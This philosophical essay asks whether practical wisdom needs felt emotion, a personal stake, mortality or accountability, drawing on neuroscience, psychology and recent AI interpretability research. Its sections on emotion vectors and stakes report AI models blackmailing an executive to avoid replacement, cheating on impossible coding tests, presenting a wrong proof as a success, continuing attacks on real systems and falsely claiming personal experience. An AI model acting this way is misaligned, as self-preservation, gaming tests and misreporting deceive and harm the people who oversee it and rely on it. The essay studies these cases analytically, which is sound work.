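The best-known evidence that judgement fails without emotion comes from neurology. Antonio Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. Their intelligence was largely intact, but their emotional reactions were weak and they made terrible decisions in daily life. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes one such patient who drove to the laboratory on an icy road. Other drivers braked in panic and skidded, but he stayed calm and crossed the ice safely. The next day he spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment. When the researchers finally told him to come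 on the second date, he said that was fine.

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means "of the body"). People learn to associate options with bodily reactions, such as a tightening stomach. When they consider a similar option later, the reaction returns and marks it as good or bad, so they don't have to work through every consequence. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, compare a negative marker to an alarm bell.

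The group designed the Iowa gambling task to study this. A player starts with $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how long the game will last. In two of the decks, every card wins $100, but occasional penalties total $1,250 for every ten cards, so the player loses $250 per ten cards. The other two decks pay only $50 a card, but their penalties total $250 for every ten cards, so the player gains $250.

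In a 1997 experiment with ten healthy people and six patients, the researchers measured how much players sweated before each choice and paused the game periodically to ask what they knew. Healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from a bad deck, and to prefer the good decks, apparently before they could say which were which. On average they had a hunch by about the 50th card and understood the game by about the 80th. The patients showed no such sweating and kept drawing from the bad decks, even after several of them had worked out which decks were bad.

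Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players knew so little. The original researchers had asked broad questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game", and people often leave out what they are unsure of. Maia and McClelland put those questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire. After the 20th card, and then after every ten, the second group rated each deck, estimated its average result and named the deck they would pick if they had to stick to one. At every stage, most of them could identify a deck that had given them good results so far. They identified such decks more reliably than they chose them, perhaps because some were still exploring. If players already know which decks are better, we need not suppose that an unconscious signal is guiding them.

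Maia and McClelland did not measure sweating, so an early bodily signal remained possible. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, repeated the study with 32 people and measured both sweating and knowledge. Most players knew enough to guide their choices after about 40 cards. Before then, their sweating ahead of each choice did not differ between good and bad decks. A study of this size could miss a weak signal. But Fernie and Tunney also point out that the early difference in sweating in the 1997 experiment was never statistically significant, so there was already little support for the claim that bodily signals come before knowledge.

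Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis concerns a signal that helps people act on what they know, so it does not depend on players being ignorant. The clearest examples of people lacking this signal are the patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose them.

However, the patients may choose badly because they have trouble dropping a learned habit. The bad decks look good at first, and one of them gives nine wins in a row before a loss of $1,250, so players have to stop choosing decks they have just learned to prefer. Patients with this kind of damage have trouble making such changes even in very simple tasks, and some can report that the rule has changed while still following the old one. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reshuffled the cards so that the bad decks had no early advantage, the patients played about as well as healthy people. Maia and McClelland (2005)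 argue that if a lack of somatic markers were the cause, the patients should have struggled with either order.

Bechara and colleagues think dropping a habit also requires an emotional "stop" signal. Maia and McClelland reply that the damaged region has direct connections to the striatum, a deeper part of the brain that helps select actions, so a stop signal would not have to travel through the body.

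The reshuffled game seems to measure how well patients learn from wins and losses when they have no habit to drop, and they did well. They may therefore have trouble changing what they are already doing when they learn something new. Claude Mythos 5 had a similar problem when it kept attacking real systems after seeing evidence that they were real.

### A feeling or only a signal

Even if Damasio's hypothesis is right, it does not show that good judgement needs felt emotion. Damasio describes somatic markers as feelings, but he allows that they can work unconsciously, and that the brain can bypass the body and use a record of how the body would have reacted. Bechara and colleagues repeatedly describe the missing signal as "conscious or not". The patients may have lost a warning signal that healthy people feel, but their decisions may have suffered because they lost the signal itself rather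 than the feeling of it. The experiments measured sweating and choices, so they cannot separate these two explanations.

A simple computer program can learn to play the gambling task well. It keeps a running average of what each deck has paid, usually picks the deck with the highest average, and occasionally tries another. The averages guide its choices as somatic markers guide ours in Damasio's account, and nobody thinks the program feels them. This shows only that an unfelt signal can be enough when experience supplies clear results. The daughter in the hospice has one decision to make rather than a hundred, and she will get no clear measure of whether she made it well.

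The patient with the two appointment dates had a different difficulty. He could evaluate the dates, but he had no sense that the choice was too trivial for half an hour's thought. Most people would have become bored or embarrassed. A machine also needs a way to stop deliberating, which engineers can provide by having it estimate whether more thought is likely to improve the decision. The same patient's drive across the ice illustrates that emotion can also do harm. Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that on some tasks patients without normal emotional reactions decide better than healthy people.

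### What psychopathy adds

People with psychopathy feel little guilt or empathy, so studying them is another way to see what emotion contributes to moral judgement. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders about moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people say that if the teacher allowed both, hitting would still be wrong but talking would be fine. The psychopathic offenders did not make this distinction. Oddly, they treated both kinds of act as wrong whatever the teacher said, and Blair suspected they were trying to make a good impression.

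Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) tried to remove that temptation in a study of 109 prison inmates. They gave the inmates a list of acts, told them how many of these most people considered wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to pick those out. Inmates with higher overall psychopathy scores did about as well as the others, although some components of the score, including emotional deficits, predicted worse performance. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found only a small relationship between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, a 2010 paper by Maaike Cima and colleagues, reported a similar result.

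These tests are easy compared with the problems that call for practical wisdom. Someone could know that hitting is wrong and still advise a grieving family badly. But if people learned what is wrong mainly through guilt and empathy, those who have so little of either should do much worse on these tests. The results fit better with the view that these emotions mostly affect whether people act on what they know.

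A machine without felt emotion would need something else to motivate it to act on its moral judgements. Its designers cannot assume that reaching a correct judgement will be enough, since a psychopath can reach one and not be moved by it.

### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Researchers can now look for signals of this kind inside a language model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). For each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt the emotion but the text never named it. They then ran the stories through the model and averaged its internal activity for each emotion. Finally, they subtracted what these averages had in common, which left a characteristic pattern for each emotion that they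 call an emotion vector.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great, had just taken some Tylenol (a painkiller) and wanted help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active just before the model replied. The user was cheerful in both versions, so the vector was responding to the danger, as an alert nurse's alarm would, rather than to the user's mood.

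To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers strengthened or weakened them while the model ran, a technique called steering. In one experiment, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The table shows how often it used blackmail in one version of this scenario.

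| Change to the model | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" strengthened | 72% |
| "Desperate" weakened | 0% |
| "Calm" strengthened | 0% |
| "Calm" weakened | 66% |

These figures come from an early version of Sonnet 4.5. The released version almost never blackmails anyone in this test, partly because it recognises that it is being tested. Steering had similar effects on cheating in seven programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the researchers strongly weakened "desperate" to about 70% when they strongly strengthened it. In some of these runs, the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical and showed no sign of anything like desperation.

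The effect of weakening "nervous" is especially relevant to the somatic marker hypothesis. The model blackmailed more often and expressed fewer moral reservations. In one run it calmly argued that blackmail was ethically justified. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that weakening "nervous" may have removed the model's hesitation. Damasio's patients also seemed to lack a warning signal, but the model lost more than they did, because it also began to defend the bad choice.

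The vectors also influence preferences. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people. Strengthening the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and strengthening the "hostile" vector made it less likely. An internal signal can therefore move a model towards or away from an option, which is part of what motivation does.

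Sofroniew and colleagues call this "functional emotions", and say that it does not imply that the model feels anything. They point to several differences from human emotion. The model has no heartbeat or hormones, and it uses the same vectors for its own replies, for the user and for characters in stories. They also found no lasting mood. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, though the model can reactivate the same vector from earlier text.

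### Whether these are emotions at all

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), two psychologists who study emotion, think that even "functional emotions" is too generous a term for what Claude has. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, they don't treat conscious feeling as essential to emotion. They hold that emotions serve both to interpret a situation in light of its context and to reorganise how a person thinks. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They find partial evidence of the first function in Claude and argue that it lacks the second.

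They make a good point that the study mostly measured what the model wrote and chose. Their claim that nothing in the model narrows or speeds up is less secure, because they infer it from the fixed structure of each pass through the network. How much the network draws on each earlier word still depends on the content, so a strong "desperate" signal could in principle make it give some considerations too little weight. In one steered run, the model concluded that a threat was its "only chance to survive", which at least reads like narrowed attention. Researchers would have to measure the processing itself to find out whether it narrows.

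Goldenberg and Gross also object that the model has a single stable pattern for each emotion, whereas in the human brain the same emotion produces different patterns on different occasions. But Sofroniew and colleagues obtained each vector by averaging over many stories, which yields one pattern per emotion no matter how much the pattern varies between stories.

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) uses Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, to suggest that the vectors may instead track situations, such as having few options left, which human writers happen to describe in emotional language. In one episode, the model failed to prove something, settled on a trivial trick and presented a wrong proof while its "satisfied" vector rose. Peiris thinks this fits a change of situation better than an emotion, since the model had achieved nothing. However,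 people also feel satisfied with proofs that later turn out to be wrong. Stronger evidence is that strengthening a "perfectionist" personality vector made the model more careful about destructive actions, much as strengthening "paranoid" did. Peiris proposes checking whether the emotion vectors respond when a model conceals what it is doing, because a monitor that tracked only emotions might miss the concealment.

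It is also unclear how far the findings extend to other models. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, extracted emotion vectors from two small open models. In both, the vectors fell along a line from unpleasant to pleasant that matched human ratings about as well as Claude's did. The researchers did not try steering, so the study doesn't show whether the vectors affect those models' behaviour.

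The disagreement over the word "emotion" matters less for practical wisdom than one might expect, because on either reading a signal inside the model registers something important about a situation and changes what the model does. If Peiris is right, the signal may not even need to resemble an emotion, let alone a felt one.

### Compassion without a shared body

The steering experiments also bear on a proposal to build artificial practical wisdom on compassion. Compassion usually means an emotional response to someone's suffering that motivates a person to relieve it. Graves and Compson argue in *Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being* that a compassionate AI would explicitly aim to relieve suffering, whereas other systems aim at some proxy for that goal. A machine has no body that illness or hunger could hurt, so it cannot share a patient's suffering as a fellow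 patient might. But it could look for signs of suffering, give great weight to relieving it and check whether its help had worked. If that is enough for compassion, an AI does not need a body like the patient's to be compassionate.

This would give a system a goal that cleverness alone does not provide. It would also partly meet the requirement in some psychological models of wisdom that a wise person be concerned for others. But the proposal still relies on proxies. If a system judged its success by how often patients complained, it might learn to discourage complaints.

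Graves and Compson point out that compassionate care improves patients' health and satisfaction, and hope AI could extend these benefits. But part of the benefit may come from a patient's belief that somebody feels for them. A system that felt nothing could not honestly encourage that belief, and the patient might feel cheated on finding out.

Compassion can also lead to bad decisions. In the hospice, the quickest way to spare the father pain would be to tell him that his son is doing well. Sofroniew and colleagues saw something similar when they strengthened Claude's "loving" vector. A user had written that their paintings predicted disasters and that they were now scared to paint. The unaltered model politely explained how coincidences can mislead people and suggested a test. With "loving" strengthened, it told the user that the paintings were a profound gift. With "loving" weakened, it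 rejected the belief more bluntly. Neither change made the model wiser. Compassion can supply a motive for practical wisdom, but someone still has to judge when kindness requires an unwelcome truth.

### What a judge without feelings could do

Noticing what matters does not seem to require feeling. Language models are good at listing the considerations in a dilemma, and in the overdose example a model detected a danger that the user had not mentioned. But models may lack anything that interrupts them the way fear interrupts people. A person who suddenly realises that a gun is loaded usually stops what they are doing. Mythos 5 needed an alarm strong enough to halt its task, and nothing in the evidence suggests that the alarm would have to be felt. Engineers could build one into the model or use a separate monitor.

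It is less certain whether motivation requires felt emotion. The steering experiments show that signals which may be unfelt can strongly influence a model's behaviour, but steering with "desperate" moved it towards blackmail. A wise judge needs motives that favour other people's good and stay strong when a task goes badly. Researchers can test whether a model can have motives that stable. Whether having them would count as caring is the dispute between Semler and Véliz about unfelt desires. Some philosophers also argue that someone with nothing to lose cannot care.

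Feeling the right thing is the only task that a system without feelings cannot do. Aristotle held that emotions come with pleasure or pain, so a state that worked like grief would not meet his standard unless it also hurt. A functionalist might answer that anything that worked exactly like grief would hurt. But Sofroniew and colleagues found nothing close to an exact match, so this reply does not apply to current models.

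The Stoics thought that an ideally wise person would feel joy but not grief. In their view, grief rests on the mistaken belief that something other than a flaw in one's own character can be truly bad. Few people now accept this, but the Stoics did have a demanding idea of wisdom.

The usual argument that a good person must grieve is that grief shows what the person valued. If a man arranges his best friend's funeral perfectly but feels nothing, people will suspect that he never cared much about his friend. Their suspicion is fair because people who care about their friends normally grieve for them. But a lack of grief would not reveal the values of a system that would feel nothing whatever it valued, so people would have to judge them by what the system protects and what it gives up.

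Right feeling seems to belong to living well more than to judging well. A nurse who has seen a thousand deaths may no longer feel sad at each one, but she still knows what the families have lost and advises them as well as she ever did. People may be sorry for her, and Aristotle might say that she has lost part of her virtue, but it would be strange to say that her judgement had got worse. Her case counts against the objection that a person who feels no grief has not fully understood the loss. A system without right feeling could not be practically wise in Aristotle's full sense, but it could still tell the daughter, correctly, that it is natural to cry for a father she was often angry with, though it would be dishonest to add that it was grieving too.

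## Whether wisdom requires a life with something at stake

The hospice nurse who advises the daughter can be hurt and will die, and she has seen what became of families who took her advice. Some philosophers think judgement requires this kind of life, because things can matter only to someone who has something to lose.

### Computers that "don't give a damn"

In a 1979 essay on what it takes to understand ordinary language, the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". One of his examples, which also appears in Lancaster University's lecture notes *The Prospects for AI*, concerns a friend's pet rat that used to follow her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passers-by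 applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", with connotations of being simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator could choose the right one only by seeing that the incident was embarrassing, and that only a being with a sense of self that events can injure knows what embarrassment is.

This was partly a prediction about what machines could do, and that part was wrong, since language models now translate such stories well. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland’s understanding*, defends the argument but accepts that models pass the easier tests Haugeland set. One test was to work out what was wet in the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", and ChatGPT correctly answered that it was the raincoat, not the bathtub.

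Lemelin still denies that models understand what they write. He thinks caring changes what a person's other abilities are, so engineers couldn't add it to a model as just one more ability. On his view, a person who cares and a machine that doesn't are doing different things even when they write the same sentence. This difference matters to people seeking advice only if it sometimes shows in the machine's behavior. Lemelin thinks it does, and cites a lawsuit in which a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. A lawsuit is weak evidence about why a chatbot behaved as it did, but researchers can test whether models ignore signs that a user is in danger.

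In an interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Pagondiotis and Haugeland, 2006), Haugeland explained what giving a damn involves. His main example is a scientist, who has to care whether theory and observation agree and work to remove any conflict between them. If that fails, the scientist has to face the possibility of giving up the whole theory. Haugeland calls both of these responsibility, but he means a commitment to getting things right, which is different from being open to blame.

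He was confident that computers could not have this commitment. He argued that people can refuse to follow a rule, but a machine cannot refuse to run whatever program has the highest priority. This is true of the machine, but it may be the wrong comparison. A language model cannot refuse to run its own network, just as a person cannot refuse to run on neurons. The better comparison is whether the model can turn down an instruction because of what following it would do, and models often turn down instructions that would hurt someone.

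Claude Mythos 5 is a better example for Haugeland. It held to its theory that the internet it had reached was simulated, even as evidence against the theory mounted. A scientist who did this would not be giving a damn in Haugeland's sense. But scientists sometimes do this, and since newer models did severe harm much less often, the fault is unlikely to come from something all computers lack.

### Reckoning and judgement

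In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith built a larger theory on Haugeland's remark. He distinguishes reckoning, the kind of calculation computers excel at, from judgement. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk about the same ideas, he described judgement as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" that has to suit the situation.

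Suppose a satnav directs a driver across a bridge that collapsed last night. The satnav has calculated correctly from its map, but the driver stops because she knows the map only represents the road, and she cares about the road itself. Smith argues that a system that judges must be able to tell things from its representations of them, and must treat the things as the standard for whether its representations are right. It must also distinguish what is actual from what is merely possible or impossible, and all of this has to matter to it. He thinks no current AI system comes close, including those that learn from data.

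The theory identifies a real danger, but it is hard to apply. People often fall short of the ideal Smith describes, as drivers do when they follow a satnav into a river, so a machine's failure to meet it doesn't show that the machine is worse than people. Smith also gives no clear way of telling which tasks need judgement. Translating the story about the rat once seemed to need it, but people may now want to reclassify translation as reckoning because machines can do it.

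Philosophy Now's review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, explains "giving a damn" as having "skin in the game". This natural reading conflates caring about an outcome with having something to lose by it. A judge who owns shares in a company must not try a case against it, but people still expect her replacement, who has no such stake, to care about reaching a just verdict. Smith's word "dispassionate" suggests that he would also want a judge without a stake.

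### Contact with the world

Peschl, Wagenender and colleagues, in *Can we Expect AI to be Wise?*, think the problem is more fundamental than motivation. They draw on a school of cognitive science that treats thinking as something a living body does as it deals with its surroundings, rather than something that happens only in the head. They conclude that language models lack four things required for wisdom.

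First, models know the world only through texts and images people have made, so the meaning in their answers comes from those people. Second, a wise person is open to being changed by what she learns, whereas a model imposes categories it already has. Third, models lack what the sociologist Hartmut Rosa calls resonance, a relationship in which a person and the world respond to and change each other. Finally, models extend patterns from the past, so they cannot respond to a future unlike the past.

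Peschl and colleagues report an online survey as evidence that resonance matters. Of the 191 respondents, 144 finished it. People described experiences of nature, personal growth, empathy, belonging and conversation. But the questions were about when they perceived resonance, not what they thought wisdom was, so the link between resonance and wisdom comes from the researchers' theory.

The last of the four claims is the weakest. A system that learns from the past can do more than repeat it, as AlphaGo's original moves showed. The claim about borrowed meaning also applies to many things people know. Most of what a young nurse knows about strokes comes from lectures and books, and both she and the AI system receive the daughter's account of her brother in words. The nurse can also see the daughter's face and may learn something from it that the words leave out. But that is a reason to give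 a system more information, and a camera would provide some of it without giving the system anything to lose.

Peschl and colleagues are more convincing when they say that a wise person is changed by what she learns. The nurse will remember this family, and if her advice turns out badly she will advise the next one differently. A language model does not usually learn from a conversation after it ends, unless its developers train it on the conversation or give it some form of memory. The model may never be told whether the father asked about his son.

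All these writers say that judgment requires involvement in the world, but involvement can mean being mortal, having a body to maintain, having lived through the consequences of decisions, or caring how things turn out. Humans have all four, so it is easy to mistake an argument that judgment requires one of them for an argument that it requires the others.

### Being mortal

An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) connects Haugeland's remark with death, arguing that human knowledge is rooted in the awareness that we will die, and that computers are dangerous because they cannot understand that lives and resources run out. Lemelin thinks the death that matters for Haugeland is the collapse of a whole way of making sense of things, which could happen even to a being that never died. A scientist faces such a collapse when her speciality turns out to rest on a mistake and she no longer knows who she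 is professionally.

The best-known philosophical arguments for the value of mortality concern what makes a life worth living. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams discusses a character from a play by Karel Čapek who has taken an elixir and been 42 years old for 300 years. She is bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses to take the elixir again. Williams argues that her boredom comes from having lived so long, not from her particular personality. In his view, desires such as finishing a book or seeing a child grow up give people a reason to stay alive. Over an endless life, someone with a fixed character would eventually run out of such desires, and someone whose character kept changing would in time have little connection with the person who had wanted to live.

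If Williams is right, an immortal person would eventually stop caring about anything, and so would judge badly. But his argument depends on the boredom that builds up in someone who remembers centuries of similar days. An AI system that starts most conversations afresh has no such memories, and nobody has shown that it would need desires that give it a reason to go on living in order to give good advice about someone else's life.

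Martha Nussbaum argues in *The Therapy of Desire* (1994) that many things people value depend on limits. The Greek gods cannot be brave, because nothing can kill them, and their love affairs seem less serious than those of people who can lose each other for good. Generosity also means less from someone who can never run short.

This seems to show that an invulnerable being would lack some virtues, especially courage. Since Aristotle held that anyone with full practical wisdom has all the virtues, such a being would not be wise in his sense. But it might still be able to judge when courage is called for, just as a general's adviser who is in no danger can see that an attack is reckless.

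In the hospice example, the system took into account how little time the father had left. Neither the system nor the nurse had to be dying to do this, and the nurse may be 25 and seldom think about her own death. An adviser with endless time might still give too little weight to other people's deadlines, but researchers could check for that by varying how long the father has to live in the example.

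### Having a body to maintain

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers build robots that have to keep their own internal conditions within limits. Living things do this with quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar, in a process called homeostasis, and Damasio thinks feelings are how animals register whether it is going well. The robots would be made from soft materials full of sensors, so that they could be damaged and could detect the damage. Such a robot could evaluate the things it met by their likely effect on its internal conditions. A sharp edge would then be bad for the robot itself, regardless of what its programmers thought.

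Seth gives a similar account of people in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. The brain's primary function is to keep the body alive, and moods and emotions feel good or bad because they reflect how well that is going. Seth is writing about consciousness rather than wisdom, and acknowledges having no conclusive argument that consciousness requires life. Seth's view also raises a doubt about the robots. In living things, the drive to stay alive extends down to the chemistry of every cell, which constantly rebuilds itself. A robot that monitors its battery and skin regulates a few quantities, but its materials would remain intact if the regulation stopped.

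Even if the robots succeeded, they would at first have a stake only in themselves. Aristotle reports that people call some animals practically wise for showing foresight about their own lives, and the robots' concern for themselves would be similar. It would not help a robot advise a grieving family. Man and Damasio recognise this gap and suggest that robots should also register the condition of others, as people do through empathy. But then the robots' moral concern would come from their link to other people, and it is unclear why a system would need a fragile body to have that link.

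A need to protect itself could also make a system's judgement worse. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. It had no body, and it is doubtful that it had anything to lose, but it had learned to act as though it did. Designers who gave a robot a real interest in its own survival would give it the kind of personal stake that disqualifies a judge from hearing a case.

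### Other people's problems

People also seem to judge less well when their own interests are involved, a pattern known as Solomon's paradox. Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross found it in experiments with 693 participants in all. In the first, people in relationships imagined that either their own partner or their best friend's partner had been unfaithful, then answered questions about how the situation might develop. The researchers scored the answers for wise reasoning, such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering other people's perspectives and looking for a compromise. People who thought about the friend scored higher.

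In the second experiment, some people thought about their own situation in the third person, asking why "he" or "she" felt that way. They reasoned about as wisely as people who were thinking about a friend. The third experiment compared adults aged 20 to 40 with those aged 60 to 80. The older group had lived through far more, but the gap between how wisely they reasoned about themselves and about others was just as large.

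Alex Huynh and colleagues found the same gap in two further studies with 623 participants, reported in *The Wisdom in Virtue* (2017). The gap was largest in people who cared least about living up to their ideals and contributing to others. People who cared a great deal about these things favoured wise strategies about equally for their own conflicts and for other people's. Huynh's studies measured which strategies people endorsed, and the original experiments used imagined betrayals, so neither shows how participants would behave in a real crisis.

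Grossmann writes in *Wisdom is easier when it's someone else's problem* (2026) that people easily see several sides of another person's quarrel but build a case for being right in their own. Grossmann admits to doing this too, even after studying wisdom for two decades. So a good judge does not need a personal stake in the problem, and is often better off without one. An AI system has this advantage over the daughter, who may be angry with her brother or afraid of what her father will say.

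A defender of stakes can reply that every outsider in these experiments had a life of their own. The participants knew what trust and jealousy were from their own relationships, and used that knowledge when they thought about their friend. Thinking in the third person gave them distance from their own situation, but they kept what they had learned from experience. The experiments therefore show that distance from a particular problem helps, not that a judge who had never had problems could be wise. No experiment on people could show that, because everyone has had problems.

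The reply is correct, but it leaves open what a past full of problems contributes. If it contributes knowledge, an adviser might get that from other people's accounts. The outsiders in these experiments were also thinking about a best friend, whose happiness presumably mattered to them. Although they had nothing to lose themselves, they might have reasoned worse if they hadn't cared about the friend.

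### Having lived through it

Experience does not reliably make people wise. Grossmann points out that some people repeat the same mistakes for decades, and that wisdom may depend on how people come to understand what happened to them. But people in trouble often want to hear from someone who has been through the same thing. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied what they get from it in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*.

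The researchers collected posts from two online communities for people affected by Alzheimer's disease and similar conditions, many of them caring for a relative. They analysed 1,000 of the replies by hand and found seven kinds of personal story. A reply could contain more than one kind.

| What the writer describes | Share of replies | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Dealing with doctors, care homes, insurers or lawyers | 25.7% | Questions to ask and obstacles to expect |
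| Grieving for someone who is still alive | 19.3% | Company in a long loss |
| What the family tried at home | 18.2% | Practical methods |
| A similar situation in the writer's own family | 16.0% | A sense of not being alone |
| The writer's own guilt, anger or exhaustion | 6.6% | Relief from shame |
| Realising that one person could not do it all | 5.8% | Permission to set limits |
| A danger the family had underestimated | 4.7% | A warning |

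They also had three language models answer the same posts as a fellow caregiver would, and examined 637 of the answers. The models were good at reassurance, but they tended to turn specific lessons into general ones. One person who had moved their father into a care home had learned to ask about staffing, medication and how the home handled changes in behaviour. A model was more likely to suggest speaking to a social worker. Another person had thought that turning off the stove would be enough, until their mother found another way to use it. The models mentioned dangers but rarely explained how a sensible precaution could fail.

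Goel and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's advice was better, or ask caregivers what they thought of it, so their study does not show that experience improves advice. The three models were also small and are now dated. The lesson about the stove is in writing, so a system that has read it can pass it on. Somebody had to live through the failure for anyone to know about it, but it did not have to be the adviser. A system that depends on such accounts will become out of date if care homes change and people stop writing about them. It also needs some way of learning how its own advice turned out, as doctors learn from what happens to their patients without having the diseases themselves.

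Experience also gives an adviser standing. One caregiver wrote that she felt guilty about choosing a care home but eventually realised that needing help was not a failure. Because she made that choice herself, her account is evidence that a person who loved her mother did the same thing and can live with it. A model can write the same sentence, but it has had no mother and made no such choice, so its sentence does not provide that evidence. Replies to caregivers from LLaMA, one of the three models, nevertheless sometimes included claims to have been in similar situations. The researchers also found the phrase "many caregivers have shared with me", which suggests a history of conversations that the model cannot draw on.

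Goel and colleagues think a model can honestly tell people that their feelings are common and make sense, but should not claim to have shared them. They suggest that when a person needs to hear from someone who has had the same experience, the model pass on real stories with their source or direct the person to other caregivers. A model that recognised that need and acted on it would show good judgement about a kind of support it could not provide itself.

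The hospice nurse often lacks this standing too. If she has never lost a parent, she should not tell the daughter that she knows how it feels. Her advice about the father can still be excellent, because it rests on what she has seen happen to other people.

### Caring how things turn out

Caring is the only one of the four kinds of stake that practical wisdom itself seems to require. Suppose two doctors are equally knowledgeable, but only one cares whether patients recover. They may give the same answer in a routine case. In an unusual one, the doctor who cares asks another question, looks something up, or rings the next day to see whether the treatment is working. The other has no reason to do so unless somebody is checking. Someone who doesn't care can often be right, but has nothing that would make good judgement a settled ability.

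Caring in this sense doesn't require having anything to lose. People make careful plans for grandchildren who will grow up after the planners are dead, when nothing that happens to the grandchildren can benefit or hurt the planners. Human beings may learn to care about others only because they themselves have needed care, been hurt and lost things, but it does not follow that there is no other way to come to care. Whether training is another way depends on what it produces.

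The results so far are mixed. Mythos 5 usually carried on even when it admitted that it might be harming real systems, and another model reliably gave up only after researchers told it that stopping carried no penalty. Both results suggest that these models did "give a damn", in Haugeland's phrase, but more about finishing the task or avoiding a penalty than about what happened to the people affected.

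That failure lies in what the system aims at, and giving it a body that could be damaged or a life that could end would not correct it. Developers would have to train a model to decide what to check, when to persist and when to give up according to what is good for other people, even when nobody is watching. If they succeeded, Véliz would still say that a system that feels nothing cannot care, and Semler would say that it can. But the system would do the equivalent of ringing the patient the next day, and the patient would have as much reason to trust its judgement as that of the doctor who cares.

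## Whether a wise judge must be answerable

If a patient trusts a doctor's judgement and the treatment goes badly wrong, the patient can demand an explanation, complain to the hospital or go to court, and the doctor may apologise and feel ashamed. It is much less clear what the patient could do if an AI system had made the same decision. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation with the argument that a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable".

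That argument applies whether the computer would decide well or badly, so it is an objection to giving computers authority. It counts against their wisdom only if a wise judge must be accountable.

### Two ideas of responsibility

Someone is answerable if it is appropriate to demand that they justify what they did, and to praise or blame them for it. People often call this responsibility, but that word has several meanings, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated with a story about a sea captain. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of his ship. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, and a court found him criminally responsible for his negligence. *Hart on Responsibility* calls these four senses, in order, role-responsibility, causal responsibility, capacity-responsibility and liability-responsibility.

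The doctors who called the captain responsible meant that he had the mental capacities that make praise and blame fitting. Lacey (2015) explains in *Responsibility without consciousness* that Hart thought there were two such capacities, the ability to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and the ability to direct one's own behaviour. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle.

The captain was responsible for his passengers because of his post. Someone in such a role has to look after certain things and account for how they did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that when people talk about responsibility, they can be looking back to who was at fault or forward to what someone ought to do, and a role involves both.

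Having the capacities for a role is different from holding it. A captain who had really gone mad would keep his post until somebody relieved him, even though he had lost the capacities for it. An experienced sailor travelling as a passenger would still have those capacities, but no post.

### Wise people with nobody to answer to

Practical wisdom does not seem to require a role. When the hospice nurse retires, she no longer has to account to anyone for her advice, but she is no less wise when a neighbour asks for it. Institutions sometimes remove accountability on purpose. An English court decided in 1670 that judges could not punish jurors for their verdict, and in many countries people cannot sue a judge over a ruling. These protections are meant to let jurors and judges decide cases on the merits. If having to answer for a decision were part of judging well, the protections would instead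 make them less wise.

People can make better decisions when they expect to have to explain them. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more self-critically if they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. When they know the audience's views, they tend to move towards them. A language model may similarly learn to please the people who rate its answers. Someone who judges well only when expecting questions does not have a stable ability to do so. Accountability, like a good teacher, can help people develop and use good judgement without being part of it.

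Wisdom does require the capacities Hart described. A wise judgement also has to be the judge's own. A leaflet printed with the nurse's advice is not wise, because the judgement behind the advice is hers. The philosopher Gary Watson calls this kind of responsibility attributability, and distinguishes it from accountability, which makes someone open to demands and blame. An AI system's advice would be attributable to it in roughly this sense if the advice came from the system's own way of weighing the facts, and so changed when the important facts did.

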